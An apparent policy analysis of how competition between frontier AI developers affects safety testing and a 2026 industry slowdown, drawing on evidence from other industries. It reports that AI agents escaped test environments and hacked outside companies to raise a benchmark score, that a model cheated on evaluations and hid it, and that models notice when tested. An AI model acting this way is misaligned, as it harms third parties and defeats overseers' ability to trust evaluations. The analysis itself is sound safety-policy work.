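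Better models take longer to test because they can do longer tasks. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, evaluators run each task six times because results vary, and their connection to the model allows 20 runs at once. If each run takes eight hours, the test lasts ten days. If the next model needs tasks that take 24 hours each, the test lasts 30 days. Three weeks would be enough for the first test but not the second, so evaluators could feel more rushed even if no developer had cut their time.

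Some of the testing also takes skilled people, however much computing power is available. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long a person would need to do them. Its estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider either figure reliable. Somebody has to look at what the model did to tell a clever solution from a dishonest one, and this takes longer when the model is better at hiding its cheating.

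New tests can be expensive too. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder test of hacking ability would require it to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Other work mainly takes staff time. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

Developers can ease some of these limits by raising the usage cap, paying for computing power or admitting testers earlier, so a shortage of capacity may itself result from hurry. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that short testing windows, limited access and costly tests all seem "downstream" of companies giving access voluntarily and evaluators having to stay on good terms with them.

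Claude Opus 4.6 shows how the two explanations can combine. Apollo Research, a company that tests whether models deceive their users or supervisors, received a first version on January 24, 2026 and a second on January 26. It decided that the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop and declined to give a formal assessment. The difficulty of the experiments was a technical limit, but Anthropic released the model on February 5 without waiting for them. If capacity is the main problem, evaluators with more staff and computing power should be able to finish their tests in the time they get, but if the main problem is competition, developers will keep giving them the model a week before launch, however well equipped they are.

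### Do releases cluster?

The forecast also implies that developers bring releases forward when a rival is about to launch. No published study seems to have tested this statistically. Rivals often release models close together, as when Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot released three within eight days in the summer of 2026, but this is weak evidence because there are so many releases that some would fall close together by chance.

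Suppose five developers each release six models a year at random times. For any given release, rivals have 24 others that year, so the chance that at least one falls within seven days before or after it is:

1 − e^(−24 × 15/365) = 63%

In the same example, three different developers would release models within eight days of one another about twice a year by chance. A useful study would therefore need a full list of releases, and the analyst would have to decide which models count before looking at the dates. The analyst could then shift each developer's series of releases by a random number of weeks, repeat this thousands of times, and see how often the shifted calendars contain as many closely timed releases as the real one. This preserves the spacing between each developer's releases while removing any link to its rivals' timing. To detect a rise from 63 to 75 per cent reliably, the study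 would need roughly 120 releases, or four years of data at this rate.

Release dates could still cluster for reasons other than racing. Developers may launch around the same conferences or receive new chips in the same months. Clustering also doesn't show that testing suffered. A developer might finish a model but hold it until the day after a rival's launch to draw attention away from the rival, which would give its testers extra time. The analyst would therefore have to check whether testing periods were shorter when a rival had just launched or was expected to. Internal plans would be better evidence, because they would show whether the developer had moved the release date.

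### Models held back or released in stages

Developers have sometimes delayed releases by choice. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It then released increasingly large versions, ending with the full one that November. Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

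These cases fit the race models better than they may seem to. A leader with no close rival loses little by waiting, and in 2019 OpenAI was well ahead and had little revenue from such models to lose. The first Claude is stronger evidence of restraint, because Anthropic gave up the chance to launch a popular chatbot before ChatGPT. But Anthropic released Claude within four months of ChatGPT's launch, as a race model would predict. Its decision in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners also came when it thought the model was unusually capable at hacking.

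OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain this way because rivals were close, although the Hugging Face breach had given the company another reason for caution. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed the model earlier in the year over its hacking ability. OpenAI released it in September, first to a limited group of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. The company had announced before the release that only a group of testers would initially have access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

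GPT-5.6 also began as a preview for a small group, on June 26, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government had asked for the limited preview, so the case provides little evidence about what OpenAI would have chosen on its own.

A developer loses less from a staged release than from a delay, because it can announce the model, start serving its most valuable customers and keep testing before everyone else gets access. If competition matters, we might expect developers to replace long delays with short stages. The change from nine months for GPT-2 to days for GPT-6 Astra fits this expectation, though two models from one company can't establish a trend. Staged releases also make testing windows harder to compare, since the window could end when the first customer gets access or at the general release.

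### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting in outside evaluators before a model was finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late, because a model can do harm while the company is still training it or using it internally. The Hugging Face incident happened during safety testing, so a longer window just before release would not have prevented it. Apollo adds that outsiders who see only the model can't judge the company's monitoring, and that models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them.

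Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

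This reason is hard to dismiss, since publishing the evidence might speed up the race that worries the evaluators. Withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead. Either way, competition affected what the public could learn, though it did not shorten the evaluators' access.

OpenAI followed with a narrower programme. After Anthropic pledged to admit evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised on September 12 to give them employee-level access as well, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants. Their terms differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes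 a six-week project with access "not comparable" to that of employees. OpenAI decides which further requests to grant. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes it does not meet Altman's pledge. Safety researchers who spoke to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) also thought it fell far short. As in the laboratory races, one player's move prompted a similar move by the other, this time towards caution. However, OpenAI matched the other company's announcement more closely than it matched the access that company gave.

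Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are both longer than the 20 business days in the EU code. They are still consistent with the forecast that competition shortens testing, because the race models predict cuts to safety work that delays a release. An evaluator who works alongside the company's staff need not delay anything, so a developer in a close race could admit one for months and still launch on the planned day. The greater drawback for the developer is the risk that secrets leak to rivals, which would explain why both companies kept the right to redact. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined, so outsiders will be able to compare that record with the broader assessment that the two intend to begin in early 2027.

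## The 2026 slowdown as a test of the models

Unlike admitting an evaluator, delaying the next model's training gives a developer's rivals time to catch up. In the second half of 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind said that AI should advance more slowly, and Anthropic and OpenAI held back some of their training. The models of competition give different predictions about whether a developer would hold back training and how its rivals would respond.

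### From the July breach to the December deadlines

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the number had passed 1,200 a day later. Axios reported that the signatories thought "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

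OpenAI did slow down alone, at least in part. After the breach, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company had also delayed its new model, Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7. Anthropic said on August 14 that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Later that month, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

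On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, endorsed the essay within an hour, followed by OpenAI's Sam Altman at lunchtime and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, in the evening.

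Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They saw these public statements as an illegal pact between competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). On September 29, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers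 agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the accord's six signatories had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

Developers kept releasing new models throughout the autumn. The testing company Artificial Analysis counted four Gemini 4 models released by Google in the seven weeks to November 18 (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

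### What each model would lead us to expect

The table gives the predictions of three models. Nobody published them as forecasts in July, so a match with what happened is weaker evidence for a model than a successful forecast would be.

| Question | Race for a single prize | Race in which a disaster ruins everyone | Security dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a developer slow down alone? | No. | A leader will if it thinks the danger is great enough. | Only if it is fairly sure that its rivals will too, or loses little if they don't. |
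| How will rivals respond? | They keep going. | A laggard keeps going until it has caught up, and may then slow down. | They slow down once they can verify that the other developer has. |
| What can developers agree on without outside enforcement? | Measures that cost them no speed. | A speed limit too, if the danger is great enough and they can detect cheating. | A speed limit too, if each can check on the others. |
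| What will they ask governments for? | Rules with penalties. | Penalties if the danger is small, and help with monitoring if it is greater. | Ways to verify what rivals are doing. |

### Slowing down alone

The signatories' claim that no company could slow down alone was too strong, since OpenAI had paused some of its training at about the time they made it. OpenAI says that tightening its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But after the breach, even a company that cared only about winning would have had reason to stop and repair its test environment. The delay to Astra was also short. OpenAI released the model 27 days after news of the slowdown.

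Anthropic's delay is a better test because, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend. These people cannot improve the next model's capabilities while they work on these projects, so the company probably gives up more by moving them than it would by making an announcement.

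Outsiders can't see what Anthropic would have done without the pause. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a blatant deception. The METR evaluators who work inside Anthropic could help settle this by reporting when the company had originally scheduled its next pretraining run and what it used the chips for during the pause.

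If the delay is real, it counts against the simplest prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer never gives up time for safety, but it does not necessarily support the models with a shared disaster. In the numerical example for Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers that care only about their own profits race unless the danger exceeds 6 per cent a year. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent chance spread evenly over the decade is about 1 per cent a year, far too low to make such a developer slow down.

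Two explanations fit the delay. Anthropic's leaders may fear lesser disasters that would be more likely and could still ruin the company. Amodei warned of one in September, when he said that rogue agents might take over the internet in as little as six months. The leaders may also care about harm to other people, which would lead them to slow down at a lower level of danger.

### How rivals responded

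Competitors made statements similar to Amodei's within nine hours, but they would have to give up much more to match his company's later delay. In a November 30 post, OpenAI proposed common limits and mentioned the pause it had already taken in September. Google does not appear to have announced a delay of its own, although Hassabis had called Amodei's direction correct.

A model that goes on sale in October has usually finished pretraining months earlier, so a developer that slowed its training in September would have kept releasing models all autumn. Google's release of four models in seven weeks therefore doesn't prove that the company ignored its chair's advice or exploited OpenAI's pauses. Artificial Analysis describes Google as continuing to accelerate, which suggests that it was already speeding up before its rivals paused. Showing that Google exploited the pauses would require evidence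 that it brought forward a training run after learning of them. Because of the same lag, Anthropic's delay should first show up in its releases in 2027.

The order in which developers slowed down is also hard to interpret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader slows down first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, considered Anthropic the leader in September, yet OpenAI had paused in August while Anthropic saw no need to. OpenAI may have thought itself ahead because of models it had not released. Positions changed quickly, too. A Gemini 4 model took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking on October 28, but by November 18 Anthropic and OpenAI both had models ranked above Google's latest.

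Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimated that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems in the autumn as Anthropic was now giving up. If so, Anthropic gave up only the lead it had gained from OpenAI's pauses, and its relative position was no worse than in the summer. A developer that reciprocates restraint would do this, but so would one that takes its time whenever it has a comfortable lead. Because the responses fit several models, they can't be used to choose between them.

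### An agreement on audits

Developers agreed on audits and controls, but by early December they had not agreed on a speed limit. Race models predict this because hiring an auditor need not delay a company's next training run. In Gan's analysis, an accord without a speed limit leaves the incentive to race unchanged. The deadlines also allow the audits to be undemanding at first. Reuters reports that the minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, a month after the companies must hire their auditors.

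The same outcome has explanations that don't involve a race. The White House sponsored the accord, and the administration opposed a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Berkowitz found no comparable change of view in China. A government that holds Bessent's view would leave speed out of an agreement even if every company wanted a limit.

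Speed is also harder to define. OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and to set the first threshold according to whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that the proposal names no first limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty for violations. In October, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, in The Information, predicted that agreement among the developers would be difficult. Even companies that sincerely wanted a speed limit could need more than three months to design one.

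In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of technology executives' manifestos, doubts that monitoring without penalties will achieve much. Amodei had compared METR's role at Anthropic to that of bank regulators, and Karpf replies that bank regulators have an effect because the government can punish the banks. The objection is strongest if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, an evaluator with no power to punish could still help by showing each developer that the others are keeping their word.

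### Who asked for common rules

Every model in the table predicts that developers will want common rules or ways to check on one another, so the July letter and the endorsements of Amodei's essay aren't evidence for one model over another.

The companies' detailed requests are somewhat more useful. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and control the pace of frontier development. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he wants to block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. A developer that feared only its rivals' intentions could ask for inspections alone. Asking for a ban on some training runs makes more sense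 if the developer also expects rivals to cheat when they can, or doubts its own willingness to hold back.

Critics suspect the leading companies want protection from competition. On September 12, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the established companies they are supposed to restrain. By that standard, Anthropic's delay counts in its favour, though Sacks did not say how much slowing down would be enough.

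Amodei's positions on state law and liability also make protection a less convincing motive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that complying with the law should not shield companies from lawsuits. An established company seeking protection would have good reason to want the opposite on both. But Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and an expensive testing programme, so compulsory versions of these would cost it less than they would cost a newcomer. Legislators could test the motive by offering a law that limits only the largest training runs and exempts smaller companies.

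Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that technology companies have often called for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. Records of what the companies' lobbyists and trade associations ask for would therefore be better evidence than the companies' essays.

### Measuring six weeks against the lead

Amodei calls the delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the table, "a few months" means three.

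| Lead | Length | Share used up by a six-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| Over another American developer | 13 weeks | 46% |
| Over Chinese models, low estimate | 26 weeks | 23% |
| Over Chinese models, high estimate | 52 weeks | 12% |

So the delay could use up nearly half of a lead over OpenAI or Google, if those companies kept going at full speed and Anthropic made no other progress. In practice Anthropic would lose less, since it can keep improving the models it has already pretrained. The delay may also grow, because Amodei said the company would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January.

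METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that pace, six weeks bring about as much progress as 12 weeks did in late 2025. Even if progress stopped completely for those six weeks, Anthropic would advance about 1.8 times as fast over the year as before. It is therefore giving up a considerable part of its possible lead while still moving much faster than in 2025.

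Amodei argued in his September essay that China limits any slowdown, because Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. By his figures, American companies could make four six-week delays before using up a six-month lead. They could delay longer if Chinese developers depend on American models, for instance by training on their answers, because slower American progress would then slow Chinese developers too. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks that American companies have made such copying harder, and that a growing lead over China made them more willing to wait. Being more willing to wait as the lead grows would fit both race models and the security dilemma.

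The 14-day waiting period delays research less, at least for now. If a new model speeds up research by 20 per cent compared with the previous one, researchers without it take 14 days to do what would have taken about 11.7 days with it, so they lose about 2.3 days. If a new model doubled the speed of research, they would lose seven days. The delay therefore grows as AI gets better at improving itself, which is the danger the rule is meant to slow. A developer in a close race would also be most tempted to drop the rule at that point.

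### How antitrust law changes the payoffs

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, and customers who win a case can recover three times their losses. A company may slow down on its own or follow a rival's example, as long as the two have no agreement. Anthropic accordingly describes its steps as voluntary and unilateral, but the subscribers cite the executives' public statements in their lawsuit as evidence of an agreement.

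In the stag hunt, each developer gets 3 if both are careful, and a developer has to be 67 per cent sure that its rival will be careful before being careful is the better choice. If being careful together carries an expected legal cost of 0.3 for each, the payoff falls to 2.7 and a developer has to be 83 per cent sure. If the cost is more than 0.5, rushing is better even against a careful rival, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of a lawsuit is also likely to make developers less confident in each other, because it discourages the conversations in which they could offer reassurance.

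The subscribers have an economic argument. A developer that alone stops releasing new models soon loses customers to its rivals. If all developers stop together, none loses customers this way and each saves the cost of a new model, but customers have to make do with older models. A cartel with no interest in safety would want the same arrangement, so a court would need evidence of what the companies were trying to prevent and whether a narrower agreement would have been enough to prevent it.

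Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies talk about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' answers to a question about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law ordering every developer to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem because the companies would not need an agreement among themselves.

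Clear guidance from regulators would also help test which game the companies are in, which the events of 2026 did not. If it is a stag hunt and legal risk is the main obstacle, the companies should start coordinating on speed soon after regulators remove that risk. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would still prefer to rush and would probably find another reason not to coordinate.

### Alarm, chips, politics and the stock market

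Many people inside the companies seem to be sincerely alarmed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no developer had made enough progress on safety "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. An executive who felt no alarm might have paused to keep researchers, because the staff's fears affect the company's payoffs whether or not its leaders share them.

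Politics gave the companies another reason for restraint. Berkowitz notes that the endorsements came 51 days before the midterm elections, when legislators were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Voluntary restraint may have looked less burdensome than a law written by angry legislators. Altman also said that the shift towards safety would be worth the tradeoffs because it would maintain confidence in American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). In a reputation commons, every developer would have this motive to maintain confidence.

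A developer short of chips may lose less by pausing training, because it can use the freed chips to serve paying customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was short of chips in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. But demand for Astra caused that shortage, and OpenAI had paused its training before it released Astra. OpenAI's new monitoring also uses extra computing power, which would be a strange choice if the company was mainly trying to save chips. Lack of money can't easily explain Anthropic's delay either, since the company had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record.

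That listing is a possible motive. Karpf notes that Amodei was very concerned about AI in September, but not enough to postpone selling shares. Altman did postpone OpenAI's listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. By Karpf's standard, that makes OpenAI's concern more credible. But OpenAI may also have postponed because it expected a worse reception from investors than Anthropic, which had just reported two profitable quarters.

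Anthropic delayed a training run 11 days after selling its shares, which it would have had less reason to do if it had called for a slowdown only to make them attractive. Its share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to cause a heavy loss, and some may have thought that a reputation for caution would bring in customers. But one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and other news may have moved the price.

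Mowshowitz has a different objection, which applies even if Amodei is sincere. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that its safety practices spread to other companies, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks spreading these practices doesn't justify the acceleration as long as even Anthropic's are inadequate, especially since a company in second place can set an example too. Amodei answers that the example is more effective when it comes from the leading company.

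Researchers can forecast now whether Anthropic will extend its delay in January. If competition determines how long the company waits, a strong new model from OpenAI or Google in December should make an extension less likely. If its safety standard does, the decision should depend on whether security and alignment have improved enough, and the company should be able to show its evaluators the results it relied on.

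## Evidence from other industries on competition and safety

Anthropic's decision in January will add only one case to the small number available. There are few frontier developers, they publish little about their safety testing, and they all face much the same competition at the same time. In some other industries, researchers can compare thousands of firms or projects, measure the quality of their work, and see how it varies with the number of rivals. The size of the effects in those industries is a poor guide to AI, but the conditions under which competition does harm may also apply there.

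### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, which lets researchers measure how hurrying affects quality. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used 20,434 of these structures to test a model much like the AI race models. In their model, an important protein attracts more scientists, each fears that another will publish first, and so each stops work too early.

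Hill and Stein rated each protein's importance by predicting how many citations a paper on it would attract, using only facts that scientists knew at the start, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers. Teams raced each other for about 6 per cent of proteins at the 10th percentile of importance and about 10 per cent of those at the 90th. They finished the more important proteins two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, but the resulting structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical structure of a more important protein is worse than about three-quarters of the less important ones.

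The quality gap could arise because important proteins are harder to solve, but adjusting for their size and complexity reduced it by only a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to cover as many proteins as possible, and which published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other labs. As importance rose, quality fell less steeply in these groups than in other labs, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap. Hill and Stein prefer this smaller estimate of the effect of competition, and consider it conservative because the public groups may compete a little too.

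Structures that were actually part of a race scored about the same as the rest, which fits the argument less well. Hill and Stein explain this by arguing that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, which the record of actual races captures poorly. In their survey, structural biologists who imagined a project of modest importance put the chance of a rival at 57 per cent, and those who imagined an important one put it at 72 per cent. In the archive, only about 8 per cent of the competing labs' structures were in a recorded race. The survey and archive figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that many scientists hurry to beat rivals who don't exist, as developers in a security dilemma might.

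In an experiment within the survey, Hill and Stein told some of the 309 structural biologists that a rival was very likely and others that one was very unlikely. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17, but the first group's score on a list of planned quality checks was only 3.4 per cent lower. People may not like to admit that they would skip checks, so the true effect could be larger.

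Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race to publish first received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners. These scientists rushed even though second place kept most of the reward. AI developers might likewise rush even if AI has no single winner, a possibility that critics of the AI race models raise.

Other scientists later closed about three-quarters of the quality gap by determining the same protein structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer can also fix many faults after release, but it can't undo a catastrophe or recall a model that people have already downloaded.

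### Customers who want a lenient test

New York State licenses private garages to carry out its mandatory car emissions tests. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't undercut one another as sellers do in the Bertrand model. They can still compete by passing cars that should fail, which benefits the driver but adds to the pollution other people breathe. A driver whose car fails is 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and the garage then also loses profitable repair work.

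Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the cars' make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only 7 per cent of cars fail, so each additional rival led a garage to pass a little over 1 per cent of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising with each rival up to the fifth or sixth.

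Garages with many others nearby could also differ in other ways, but two comparisons suggest that competition explains their higher pass rates. Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, so they have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby, and neither did pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners rarely shop around.

New garages were under the most pressure, since about three-quarters of them stopped testing within two years. Without nearby rivals, they passed about 1 percentage point fewer cars than established garages. But each rival raised a new garage's pass rate by 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for an established one, so a new garage becomes more lenient than an established one once it has five rivals nearby. A start-up developer that will run out of money unless it wins customers soon is in a similar position.

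### When the test is harder to cheat

In one case in the same study, competition made no measurable difference. Before a test, a mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer. This also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has checked the car, and setting them again takes a good deal of driving. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 may take the test with two indicators unset, and newer cars with only one. In a University of California, Riverside study that Bennett and colleagues cite, erasing the codes worked on half of the failing cars under the looser rule and about a quarter under the stricter one.

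Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 percentage points for older cars but had almost no effect for newer ones, although both went to the same garages in the same years. A modest tightening of the rules seems to have removed the effect of competition, though it may not have ended all cheating.

One weakness of the comparison is that newer cars fail less often under any rules, so competing garages have fewer failures to hide. Comparing only cars from 2000 and 2001 would be more convincing. Still, pass rates rose with every model year except 2001, when they dropped sharply, so the stricter rule did make the test harder to pass.

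These garages resemble AI auditors more than AI developers. Under the White House accord, each of six companies is to hire its own outside auditor, and an auditor that wants its contract renewed has the same reason to be lenient as a garage does. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar result for bond ratings, which rose because a third rating agency entered the market. A wider choice of auditors could therefore weaken AI audits, unless the accord's minimum standards leave auditors little discretion.

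### Two industries that policed themselves

Competitors can also try to restrain one another. The American chemical industry set up its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole industry's reputation had suffered, and the share of Americans who viewed it favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for reducing pollution.

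King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies, using emissions reports from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After 1990, members reduced their emissions no faster than before, while nonmembers began reducing theirs faster.

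Members improved more slowly than non-members in the simpler analyses. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, so they conclude only that the programme did not help its members improve faster. The study measured emissions, which are only one part of safety, and did not cover accidents. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling viewed the programme more favourably, citing an analysis that credits executives with pressing laggards to comply. That pressure may have been real, but King and Lenox did not detect an effect on emissions.

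American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. According to the oil spill commission, about 20 people inspect each site every two years. An inspection takes five to six weeks, including two at the plant, and nobody may inspect their own company. INPO grades each site from 1 to 5 and shows every grade to the heads of all the companies at a closed meeting.

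A bad grade from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) embarrasses a plant's operators and raises their premiums with the industry's mutual insurer. INPO also reports serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut a plant down. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors found employees asleep on the job, the owner resisted INPO's recommendations for years. An industry panel finally criticised the company's leaders so harshly that the board removed them (Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*).

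The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations wrote franker plant inspection reports when fewer people could read them. It first sent the reports to the whole industry, and inspectors chose their words very carefully. Later, it sent the full report only to the plant's owner. AI evaluators who publish their findings may also be tempted to soften them.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, judges this self-regulation a surprising success. The evidence is weaker than King and Lenox's in one respect, because every operator joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. Unplanned shutdowns became rarer after Three Mile Island, especially at the plants that had been least reliable. But the NRC also changed its oversight, and a few companies later bought many of the plants.

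The absence of another major accident is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC member as saying in 1985 that the agency saw a 50 per cent chance of another severe accident within 20 years. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of reaching 2012 without one would still have been about 40 per cent. POGO also accuses the NRC of leaving the industry to regulate itself, which casts doubt on how much the threat of federal action contributed to safety.

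### What the nuclear operators had

The table compares the two programmes with frontier AI at the end of 2026.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | Companies assess themselves every year. | Outside teams inspect every site every two years. | Some evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Six companies have agreed to hire auditors. |
| **Sanctions** | The association can expel a member but had never done so. | Poorly rated plants pay more for insurance, and the NRC can close a plant. | A company loses little by leaving a voluntary agreement. |
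| **Competition among members** | Ordinary market competition | Little at first, because states regulated prices | Intense |
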